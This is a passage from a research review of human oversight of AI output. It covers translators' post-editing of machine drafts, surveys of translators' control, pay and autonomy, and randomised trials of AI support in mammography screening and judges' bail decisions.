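The highlights on specific words cannot account for the whole gain either. One wrong acronym was not highlighted in the groups whose highlights came from human edits or the trained model, yet translators edited it 58% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second. Nobody in the group without highlights edited it. Highlights may have made people more alert in general, or these groups may have included more careful translators. The second explanation cannot apply to van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, because every translator worked in every condition.

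The results for major errors of all kinds are much less encouraging. In every group, editors left fewer major errors than the draft contained, but the automatic highlights did not consistently help. In Italian, editors left more major errors with either kind of automatic highlight than with no highlights. In Dutch, they left fewer with one kind and more with the other. Even the highlights based on human edits gave the best result in Italian and the worst in Dutch. With three editors in each group, one careless or unusually thorough person could produce differences like these.

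Results were more uniform when annotators rated quality from 0 to 100. For most drafts, the median rating rose almost to 100, whether or not the editor had highlights. A few badly wrong sentences can raise the count of major errors with little effect on the median.

The effect of highlights on how much text translators changed also varied by language. Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators who used highlights were slower with them than they later were without them, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, the same share were faster with them, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators spent a long time checking highlighted biomedical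 terms but could quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

**Most translators did not notice that highlights helped.** Both groups caught a larger share of the planted errors with highlights. Yet five of the eight translators in the Dutch experiment said highlights made no difference to whether they spotted errors, and most of those in the larger experiment denied that highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Translators liked suggestions better. Seven of the eight in the Dutch experiment said suggestions helped them detect errors, and six thought they worked faster with them, although the measurements showed no clear gain in speed and no advantage over plain highlights in finding planted errors.

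The translators' opinions favour suggestions, while the results on planted errors might favour highlights, but the evidence for a difference is too thin to decide between them. Several translators described the highlights as distracting, and three of the eight felt that deleting wrong ones slowed them down. This dislike matters in practice because people can learn to ignore marks that annoy them.

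Earlier studies suggest that inaccurate highlights are part of the problem. Shenoy and colleagues (2021), cited by Van Tellingen and colleagues, estimated that highlights need an F1 score of at least 80% to support post-editing. This score falls if the software misses errors or marks correct passages, and no system had reached 80% at the time. In a study by Liu and colleagues (2025), quality ratings for whole sentences made students faster only on sentences that were already good, and inaccurate marks confused them. But Sarti and colleagues found that even marks based on human edits did little to increase speed, so better accuracy alone may not be enough.

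These professionals' catch rates can't be compared directly with the students'. The planted errors were all meant to be critical, whereas Scourneau and De Faria Pires counted errors of every size. Sarti and colleagues also used a neural system, and van Tellingen and colleagues used a fairly small language model. Giving students and professionals the same draft from a current leading model would be the obvious way to find out how much professional experience helps translators catch fluent mistakes, but none of these experiments did that.

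### Style and creativity

A translation without errors can still sound like a translation, for example because its vocabulary is less varied than that of an original text or its sentences follow the structure of the source too closely. Linguists call such features "translationese". *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited texts with fresh translations in three datasets covering five translation directions, and concluded that post-editing exaggerates these features.

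Those translations came from older systems. Scourneau and De Faria Pires report that the wider evidence conflicts, sometimes within a single study. They cite Schumacher (2025), in which students used less varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the source's sentence structure when post-editing than when translating from scratch. Their average sentence length did not clearly differ between the two tasks.

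In their own experiment, some of a draft's style survived editing. Texts that students edited from the idiomatic draft still had a more varied vocabulary than those edited from the literal one. The difference in sentence structure largely disappeared, perhaps because the students had rewritten the literal draft's most awkward sentences. An agency could therefore get livelier French by prompting for an idiomatic draft, but that prompt seemed to make mistakes harder to catch.

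Creativity needs a different measure because it often involves deliberately departing from the literal wording. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of how AI translates memes, uses an approach that Bayer-Hohenwarter proposed in 2011. Researchers identify passages that call for a creative solution, such as a pun that doesn't work in the other language, and count how often the translator departs from the literal version.

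Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's *Creativity in translation* (2022) compared Catalan and Dutch translations of a Kurt Vonnegut story. Reviewers rated the translations that professionals made without a machine draft as the most creative, followed by machine drafts that translators had edited, and then raw machine output. The machine tended to translate literally, and the translators who edited its drafts often stayed close to them. In the pair's earlier study of a story in Catalan (2020), the translation made without a machine draft also scored highest for creativity.

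*Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) describes an experiment in which six professionals translated literary passages from English into Catalan, with and without machine drafts. They worked faster when editing a neural draft, but preferred to translate from scratch because they felt freer to be creative.

Newer drafts may restrict translators less. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had professional literary translators edit drafts from large language models. Editing took much less time than translating from scratch, and the results were similarly creative. But the edited versions also differed only slightly in creativity from the unedited drafts. This suggests that the improvement since the Vonnegut study came mainly from the machine, and that editing still added little. Castaldo and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages with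 plenty of training data.

Other evidence is less favourable to machine translation. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* cites a 2025 comparison of prompts asking ChatGPT for a creative literary translation. A short instruction to translate creatively worked best, but in most of the languages no prompt brought the output close to human translation. Another study, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), gives its main finding in its title. A publisher could therefore remove every marked error from a machine-translated novel and still have a book that readers like less than a human translation.

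## How translators and other professionals describe losing control

The translators in the post-editing experiments could change any word of the draft. At work, an agency may choose their software, lock some sentences against editing and offer a price that leaves little time for checking. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed translators about working under these conditions. The translators' answers are weak evidence of how many errors get through, but they can point to problems that a short experiment leaves out.

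### Control over the tools

*Perceived control*, which psychologists also call the sense of agency, is a person's feeling that they started an action and are in charge of it. In the surveys, *autonomy* means being able to make fully independent decisions. Survey answers about either describe how people see their own position, which they can misjudge. For example, a translator may feel in charge of a program while overlooking half of its mistakes.

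In May 2024, Jiménez Crespo asked 41 translators in the United States to answer questions on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 (*Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy*, 2024).

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| How much control do you have over the technologies you use while translating? | 76 |
| Do you have autonomy in how technology fits into your daily work? | 73 |
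| Can you choose tools, or turn them on and off, to suit the task? | 81 |
| Do you use some tools because clients, agencies or managers require it? | 48 |
| Would you like more control over the technology you work with? | 67 |
| Will you have control over how AI enters the translation process? | 47 |

The large drop from 76 to 47 is between answers to two different questions. The first was about tools that people already used, many of which they had presumably chosen. The last asked them to imagine working on a platform with AI built in. Someone who runs their own software at home could answer 90 to the first and 40 to the last without expecting their present jobs to change. The 47 is also a forecast, and no respondents reported being required to use generative AI at the time.

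More experienced translators expected to keep more control (a correlation of 0.43) and reported less forced use of tools (−0.33). They may have better clients, or enough clients to turn some down. Both correlations are imprecise because the sample included only 41 people.

Jiménez Crespo then asked who would be in control if the translator wasn't. About 73% of the answers named other people or companies, mainly developers and big technology firms (27%), agencies (14%), clients (14%) and project managers (10%). Only 6%, or about three answers, named machines or algorithms. Jiménez Crespo concludes that translators see other people in the industry as more of a threat than the software.

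Jiménez Crespo's reading of the answers is fair, though the translators were asked who would be in charge, not whom they blamed. A translator could expect an agency to make the decisions and still think the agency would never have made them without the software. But in many of the open answers, translators complain about what clients and agencies do with a tool, which supports this reading.

### What translators want to keep

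The survey stayed open until June, and 50 people completed it. Jiménez-Crespo (2025), in *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, sorted 298 of their written answers into themes with the help of a second researcher. Translators mostly used "control" to mean what happens while they translate, such as whether a program is easy to use and whether they can switch it off, and "autonomy" to mean the terms on which they take work.

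**Making the first draft.** When asked which part of the process they might lose to AI, translators most often mentioned the move to post-editing, the loss of creativity and the loss of the first version. Several said that losing the first version meant losing translation itself, and one expected humans to become proofreaders. Another, who worked in creative fields, didn't want to see any AI suggestions because they would block the translator's own ideas. These complaints are about authorship, but they also matter for checking, because translators who write the first draft judge the source text before they see the machine's output.

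One translator defined autonomy as being able to turn AI on or off "with a click of a button", and another wanted a "human-only mode". They wanted to decide by project, by passage or by time of day. This is reasonable because an AI draft that saves time on a parts list may get in the way when someone is translating an advertisement. But to choose well, translators need to be able to tell when a tool is helping them, and most could not in the experiments with error highlights.

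Freelancers often said they were autonomous because they could turn down work that came with a compulsory tool. One argued that a client who dictates the technology is starting to treat the translator as an employee. Another objected to learning new software without pay for the time it takes. Refusing a job protects the translator, but it doesn't protect the text, because the agency can offer somebody else the same job on the same terms. Translators also need other work to be able to refuse, and some established translators doubted they could go on refusing for long.

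**Overriding locked segments.** Translation software divides a text into segments, usually sentences, and an agency can lock a segment so that the translator can read but not change it. One translator expected to receive files in which AI had filled in the segments and the agency had locked some. In the past, the text in such segments more often came from a translation memory, a store of earlier human translations. Another translator wanted to be able to override a machine's approval of a segment.

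Locking can make the final text better or worse, depending on which letters the agency locks. The translator in the earlier calculations cuts an error rate of 10% to 6.7%. If the agency locks a fifth of the letters without regard to their quality, the final error rate rises to about 7.4%, because the locked letters keep all their errors. But if the locked letters come from a reliable source and only 2% of them are wrong, locking them reduces errors, because this translator would have raised their error rate to 3.7%.

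Even then, a translator who notices that a locked sentence says "must not" instead of "does not have to" cannot correct or report it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the translator has epistemic access but no causal power. The agency could keep the lock and still let translators report such errors.

Many of the translators cared about deciding the final text because they expected to answer for it. "The final translation is my work," one wrote, and concluded that the choice of tools should be theirs too. Another wanted nothing to count as translated until the translator had ticked a box. Their position resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If an agency supplies the draft, picks the software and sets the deadline, it has shaped many of the mistakes that a client will later attribute to the translator. A tick-box would make things worse for a translator who has to tick it five hundred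 times a day, because it would record them as responsible for each translation without giving them time to check it.

One translator who reported having no autonomy did not mind, and wrote that they could say what they needed and were happy with the team's technology. Others could choose their own methods even when working for agencies, particularly if they had years of experience.

### Control over the work

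The British scores are lower, partly because the question was broader. Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues surveyed members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a professional body, in summer 2024 for *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (2025). They analysed 381 responses, nearly all from freelancers. Respondents scored their control at work at 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. That is equivalent to about 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 76 in the American survey.

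The two surveys are compatible because they measured different kinds of control. The Americans rated their control over software, while the British rated how far they could exercise an appropriate level of control in their work environment. A freelancer can choose all their own software but have no say in the deadline. The British translators scored their working environment, which included having the right tools and equipment, at 4.09.

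On average, post-editing made up 23.5% of the respondents' work, and a third did none. Those who did more of it tended to feel that they had less control, that their work used their skills less, and that their relations with clients and agencies were worse. They also reported weaker professional networks, lower wellbeing and less fair pay. The weaker networks are relevant to Banks's argument that professionals need each other to catch a system's mistakes, though the survey doesn't establish that the post-editors had stopped consulting colleagues.

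Yet the people who did more post-editing were also more willing to do it, and more positive about translation technology and the usefulness of machine translation. Sakamoto and colleagues say in their summary that these people also enjoyed post-editing more, but their detailed results don't list that association. Average enjoyment was low, at 2.36. People can find post-editing bearable, or even useful, and still resent the terms on which they are asked to do it.

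Sakamoto and colleagues write that post-editing is harming translators' working lives, but a correlation can't establish that. Their data suggest another explanation. Translators with more direct clients reported more control and fairer pay, and were less willing to take on post-editing. Those who depend on agencies may therefore do more post-editing and have less control without either causing the other. Translators who are short of work may also accept post-editing because they are already in a weak position.

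### Pay and deadlines

Penet, Walker and Lambert (2026) describe that weak position in more detail in *Love's labour's found?*, which analyses answers from 216 freelance translators in the UK, collected from October 2023. Their median profit, adjusted to full-time hours, was £28,125 a year. The median salary at the time was £40,000 for graduates and £29,500 for non-graduates, and 93% of the translators had a degree. About 57% were dissatisfied with their income. Most felt they had only a little power (60%) or none (22%) to negotiate higher rates.

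It is less certain whether rates are falling. In 2024, most freelancers in the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), an annual survey of translators and translation companies, reported price drops for the first time in the survey's history. But Jiménez-Crespo cites another survey from the same year in which 70% of respondents said their rates were stable or rising. Inflation reduces the value of stable rates, which may explain some of the unhappiness.

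Translators' views on time were mixed too. Penet and colleagues sorted comments by topic and by whether they were positive or negative. About three-quarters of the 272 comments on working hours were positive, usually because people liked setting their own schedules. Most of the negative ones were complaints that tight deadlines took this freedom away. Of the 65 comments on work intensity, 58 were negative. One translator described agencies racing to the bottom and paying language specialists to clean up after a machine. Another blamed tendonitis in both elbows on working too intensively to meet deadlines.

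Those figures count comments, and one unhappy person can write several. Penet and colleagues also chose their categories after collecting the answers, so some topics got much more attention than others. The closed questions are firmer evidence, and in response to those, 72% said that working conditions had deteriorated.

Most of the translators still found their work fulfilling. Penet and colleagues call this a "motivation-satisfaction paradox" and worry that love of the job hides how poor its conditions have become. It may also hide them from clients, since an agency that can find translators willing to work for a low rate has little reason to raise it.

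### Leaving, adapting and welcoming the tools

*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) reports on a late 2025 survey of members of Quebec's professional association for translators. Of the 307 respondents who said how they felt about AI in their profession, 44% had mixed feelings, more than a quarter were positive, just over a fifth were negative, and only 4% had no strong feeling.

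Many respondents nevertheless reported losing work, and reports of clients insisting on AI recurred. More agreed than disagreed that their work was moving from translation towards post-editing. Of 197 people asked whether they were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, 29% said yes, 53% said no and the rest were undecided. Of the 48 who could supervise students on work placements, almost half had become less willing to do so or were no longer willing.

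Bowker and Rodrigues consider this situation somewhat starker than the one in Britain, where 66% of ITI members intended to stay for at least five years. The comparison is loose, because the British question didn't mention AI and was asked more than a year earlier. Among ITI members, control at work was one of the three factors most strongly associated with wanting to stay, while enjoying post-editing was not clearly linked to it. In a later summary of the survey, ITI (2026) reported that translators with unclear rates, little control over how their work is structured and no say in how projects are managed were more likely to consider leaving. If those associations reflect causes, an agency that wants to keep its translators would do better to consult them about projects than to try to make post-editing more enjoyable.

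The 2026 edition of ELIS describes an industry adapting unevenly. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a conference presentation by Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the survey as finding "widespread concerns" alongside a gradual shift from producing translations to a wider range of language services. Freelancers reported coming to terms with the change. The survey's panellists discussed learning to use AI, seeking direct clients, specialising and offering services such as editing. Of these, seeking direct clients fits the British results best, since translators with more direct clients felt more in control.

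The same presentation includes short statements from individual linguists. A marketing translator said that the job is turning into risk management, because AI errors are hard to detect, especially for people who aren't language professionals. The software's mistakes therefore create work for this translator. An industry linguist wanted the profession to combine linguistic and technical skill. Another translator refused to use AI, citing its effects on the environment, copyright, privacy and quality.

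The enthusiasts in the ITI survey included both new and veteran translators. One with 18 months' experience felt extremely confident about future opportunities, and one with 35 years' experience called technology a tool and not a threat. Sakamoto and colleagues describe such people as a small minority of those who commented. But the 381 respondents as a whole were not hostile to software in general. They scored their attitude to translation technology at 3.58, above neutral, but scored the usefulness of machine translation to them at 2.80. An American translator said automation can be good if translators have a voice in how it is introduced.

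### Who answers these surveys

All of these surveys relied on volunteers, mostly members of professional associations.

| Survey | When | Responses analysed | Whom the researchers approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Jiménez-Crespo) | May to June 2024 | 41, later 50 | Members of associations and people on social networks, who could pass the survey on |
| UK job quality (Penet and colleagues) | From October 2023 | 216 | 1,100 randomly chosen ITI members and all CIOL members |
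| UK quality of working life (Sakamoto and colleagues) | August to September 2024 | 381 | All 2,762 ITI members |
| Quebec (Bowker and Rodrigues) | November to December 2025 | 107 to 307 per closed question | All of the association's roughly 2,750 members |

The surveys may be biased in either direction. Translators who are angry about AI have a reason to respond, but those who have already left the profession won't receive a survey, so the results may miss the people who lost most. Young translators are probably under-represented too. The ITI respondents were 54 years old on average, and nearly half of the Quebec respondents had more than 20 years' experience. If experience helps people keep control, as the American figures may indicate, these samples understate the problem for beginners.

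In Quebec, 307 people said how they felt about AI, but only 197 of them answered the later question about leaving. About 58 of those, or 29%, were thinking of it. The share among all 307 would be 19% if none of the 110 who didn't answer were thinking of leaving, and 55% if all of them were. The 29% is a reasonable middle figure only if the people who gave up on the long questionnaire felt much the same as those who kept going.

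In the American sample, the figure for the use of language models, 37.7, is the average position of a slider for how often people used them. It is coincidentally close to the 37.2% of translators in a survey of 600 who had brought AI into their work at all. Jiménez Crespo argues from this match that the American sample is probably representative, but the two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't support that conclusion.

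None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they can't measure a loss of control directly. The score of 2.91 might be lower than it would have been ten years ago, or freelancers may always have felt this way. Sakamoto and colleagues plan to repeat their survey, which would help answer this question.

### Is translation a special case?

Sakamoto and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison by setting their results beside those of 3,427 academic staff at nine British universities, who were surveyed in 2019 with the original version of the same scale. The academics scored their control at work at 3.45, compared with the translators' 2.91. The translators were better off on every other factor, including stress and the balance between home and work. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that freelancers have too little power to take part in decisions about how their work is arranged.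 If so, this problem with freelancing existed long before AI, and software may simply give clients more ways to use the power they already had.

Employees can lose control in a different way from freelancers. The Polish employment advisers couldn't turn down cases, and their right to override the algorithm meant little in practice. Like the American translators, they were constrained by other people's decisions about how to use a system. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, however, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so seeing a recommendation doesn't by itself remove a professional's discretion.

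Some professionals want less discretion. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked in interviews for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Translators who complain about locked segments want more discretion. The difference may come from how sure people are of their own judgement. A translator can tell when a negation is wrong, but a recruiter who overrides a score may never find out whether the rejected applicant would have done better.

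The experts who checked automatically graded tests for Faas and colleagues are more like the translators. Those who chose which answers to look at were happier than those who tried to check them all, so choosing how to review seemed to matter even though the software had done the grading.

In the earlier experiments with radiologists and programmers, the researchers measured decisions and not feelings of control, so it is unclear whether participants felt they were losing control. All of them were free to reject the machine's output, but many accepted its errors and may have felt entirely in charge while doing so. If a hospital asked its radiologists only whether they felt in control, they could therefore say yes even while missing tumours.

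Labour economists expect some of the same pressures in many occupations. Penet and colleagues cite work by Berg and others, who argue that digital technology can take over skilled tasks, shorten deadlines and reduce the need for colleagues to talk to each other. Translators may have faced these pressures early because their work arrives as text, which is easy to send to a machine before a person.

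### Does less control mean more errors?

None of the four translator surveys measured translation quality, and few studies link translators' pay, time or forced use of tools to error counts. Translators themselves think there is a link. One respondent to Penet and colleagues' survey feared that post-editing would take away creativity and "time to do a good job". An American respondent said that a bad tool can make a job take more work.

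Suppose a translator earns £40 an hour by translating 500 words at 8p each. If an agency pays 5p a word for post-editing a machine draft, the translator must edit 800 words an hour to earn the same, so a 500-word letter gets 37.5 minutes instead of 60. This does no harm if the draft saves at least 22.5 minutes of typing and research. If it saves less, the translator has to check less carefully or accept a lower income. The agency won't see which has happened, because the letter arrives on time either way.

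Naito's example of patent examiners, who did worse work when they had less time, makes this plausible. But the examiners had less time because they were promoted, not because their pay rates fell, so nobody can work out from that study how many errors a translator would miss at 5p a word.

Taking away control over the text would clearly do damage in some cases. If an agency had locked the drafts in Minder and colleagues' experiment, it would have lost all the improvement that editing brought. This reasoning doesn't apply to control over tools. Error highlights seemed to help even translators who didn't notice the benefit, so an agency that made the highlights compulsory might get fewer critical mistakes and more complaints.

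Feeling more in control does not guarantee better results either. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, being able to adjust a recommendation made people more confident but no more accurate. But translators can read the source text and may know the client, so the ability to make changes is probably more useful in translation than it was in guessing maths scores.

Attitudes could still affect quality indirectly. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien reported in 2024 that translators' perceptions of machine translation before a task influenced the quality of their work and their productivity. This finding concerns opinions of the software, not whether translators were forced to use it. Quality could also decline gradually. If the translators with the best alternatives leave, agencies will depend more on people who catch fewer errors, and if experienced supervisors stop taking students, replacements will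 be harder to train. The surveys so far have recorded thoughts of leaving, not departures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

An agency or a university could test the direct effects fairly cheaply. It would give comparable translators the same drafts with the same planted errors, and vary one condition at a time: the rate per word, the deadline, or whether the translator may switch the draft off. Researchers would ask the translators how much control they felt they had and count the errors they left, to see whether the two are related. They would have to keep the conditions in place for weeks, because translators can tolerate almost any rate for a short time.

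## Randomised trials in hospitals and courts

Trials in working hospitals and courts come closer than laboratory experiments to showing what reviewers do when a missed error harms somebody. Researchers randomly assign patients or defendants to different arrangements of people and software, then track their outcomes. With enough cases the groups are alike on average, so a clear difference in outcomes probably comes from the arrangement. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have had randomised trials.

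### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. In Sweden, either of them can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. A second reader finds some cancers the first missed. But double reading also doubles the reading work, and many countries are short of radiologists.

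The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could select the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with software called Transpara. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more.

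Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks. Their first judgement was therefore meant to be independent of the marks, but the score could influence it. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported these results:

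| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with the software found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never do any harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment. The software group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the least dangerous kind, than the other group.

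The gain was larger than in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, where radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it as test results on recalled women confirmed its warnings. The published rates imply that among the last 26,000 or so women, radiologists found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 4.5 without it. Learning to use the software could explain the rise in the group with it, but not the fall in the group without it. That fall could easily be due to chance, because the rate of 4.5 is based on only about 58 cancers.

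### Cancers that appear between screenings

The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening misses fewer, because a woman whom the radiologists don't recall has no biopsy, and a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it.

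Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the software "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. But the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which describes the counts correctly but sounds more certain than the data justify.

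Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers in the software group and 73.8% in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the rate of false alarms was the same.

The catch rate can overstate the software's benefit because it includes cancers that might never have mattered. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates of interval cancer work out at about 82 cases with the software and 93 without it, a difference of only 11. Most of the extra cancers found at screening would apparently not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period, though some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. The interval cancers in the software group did include fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared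 with 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers present these differences only as descriptions.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature up to 2025, points out that the only randomised evidence of higher detection comes from a single Swedish trial of one AI system. Sweden recalls few women by international standards, so a programme that recalls many more might gain less, or gain in a different way.

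### Other ways of dividing the work

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. A scan went to a consensus meeting if either radiologist selected it or the software rated it highly enough, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The researchers could therefore compare several arrangements of radiologists and software on the same women. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

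That is a much smaller gain than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues think the difference may be due to the software, or to their radiologists seeing the scores and marks while reading. They wanted the scores to create a "beneficial bias", in which a high score would counter the prevalence effect by making a radiologist look harder, and a low score would make them less inclined to raise a false alarm.

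In a more recent trial of 31,301 women, software cleared low-risk scans without any human reading. Like ScreenTrustCAD, the trial applied both strategies to every woman. The software strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it recalled 14.8% more women, exceeding the limit the researchers had set.

The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI, covering 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that detection was 17.6% higher with the software, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.7, and that recalls were slightly lower.

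These estimates depend on a statistical correction. The software tagged some scans as normal in the worklist, and some radiologists read those with the software but switched to their old program for the rest, partly because the new program at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The comparison group therefore contained more of the suspicious scans. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

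| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

For recalls, the correction reverses the direction of the difference. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways and got similar answers, so the correction may well be right. Random assignment would have made it unnecessary. (Vara, the company that makes the software, also had staff among the researchers.)

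PRAIM nevertheless shows more than MASAI about what the reviewers did. If a radiologist using the software judged a scan clear but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.

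Radiologists also read the scans tagged as normal, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with roughly one for every three recalls that followed alerts. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls 15% lower. This is only a calculation, and recalls rose in the trial where software did clear scans, though that trial handled the remaining scans differently. But the calculation suggests that human review can do more harm than good on cases where the software is rarely wrong, as expected from the formula for break-even error rates. The choice between finding those 20 cancers and avoiding about 1,900 needless recalls depends on values.

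### What arbiters throw away

A British study had people settle disagreements between a radiologist and the software. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took old scans from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's decision with the software's. Pairs chosen from 22 professionals then arbitrated wherever the screening centre's rules required it. The study was retrospective, so no decision affected a patient, and the researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

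The final results were about as good as with two human readers. The software cut the number of human readings by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Before arbitration, the radiologist and software together had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors originally found only between screenings or at the next one, but fewer than a tenth were still flagged afterwards.

The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the software. The published rates imply that arbitration spared nearly 3,900 women without cancer a recall but also prevented the recall of about 117 women with cancer, or roughly 33 false alarms removed for each cancer dropped. Two human readers would have missed most of those cancers too, but arbitration still removed a good part of the benefit the software could have added.

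In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, the software had failed to mark it correctly. A careful reviewer therefore had reason to reject the software's finding, even though cancer was present. Warren and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, which made the software, think better explanations could lead arbiters to accept more of these correct findings.

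### A risk score for judges

Courts have much less evidence of this kind. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world field experiment on whether an algorithm helps a judge make release decisions. After an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit, and cash bail, which requires one. (Some people pay the bail and go free, so it doesn't always mean jail.)

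The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score their risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores and some local considerations into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

Judging whether a bail decision was right requires knowing what the arrested person would do if released on a signature bond. Release was wrong if the person then missed court or committed a crime, and requiring bail was wrong if the person would have done neither. But nobody can observe what someone who had to post bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Counting misconduct only among released people would favour a judge who released almost nobody.

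Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to use the randomisation. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with the recommendation and 1,000 without:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 600 | 605 |
| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 135 |
| Required to post bail | 250 | 260 |

The recommendation prevented 15 wrong releases. The table doesn't say how many people had to post bail needlessly in either group. But because the groups are alike, they should contain the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge released five more of those people when the recommendation was available, so five fewer of them must have had to post bail. Errors therefore fell by 20 in total:

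change in errors = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved)

This gives the difference between the two groups exactly, apart from chance, even though the number of errors in each group remains unknown.

The algorithm never decided a case alone, so the trial doesn't compare it directly with the judge. However, the researchers know what it would have recommended in every case. Where it agreed with the judge, both were right or both were wrong. In 20.7% of the cases that the judge decided unaided, the algorithm would have recommended bail but the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. In another 9.4%, the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would not have, so the outcome without bail is unknown. For these cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst possible results for the algorithm, then use the other randomised group to narrow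 the range.

The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The judge agreed with the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation did not clearly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

The algorithm alone would have been harsher, requiring bail from more people who would have behaved. For violent crime, its overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's. The researchers also had Llama 3, an older, openly available language model, decide from the same facts, and its decisions were too harsh as well.

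The result depends partly on what counts as an error. Only about 5% of the people arrested went on to commit a violent crime, while the algorithm recommended bail for over a third. Measured against violent crime alone, most of those recommendations had to be wrong, and releasing everybody would look very accurate. But the algorithm was also meant to prevent missed court dates and other crimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore vary the weight given to a needless demand for bail relative to a wrong release. For violent crime, the judge does better than the algorithm if a needless demand is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. For missed court dates, it has to be at least 1.63 times as bad. Below these values, the data don't show which is better.

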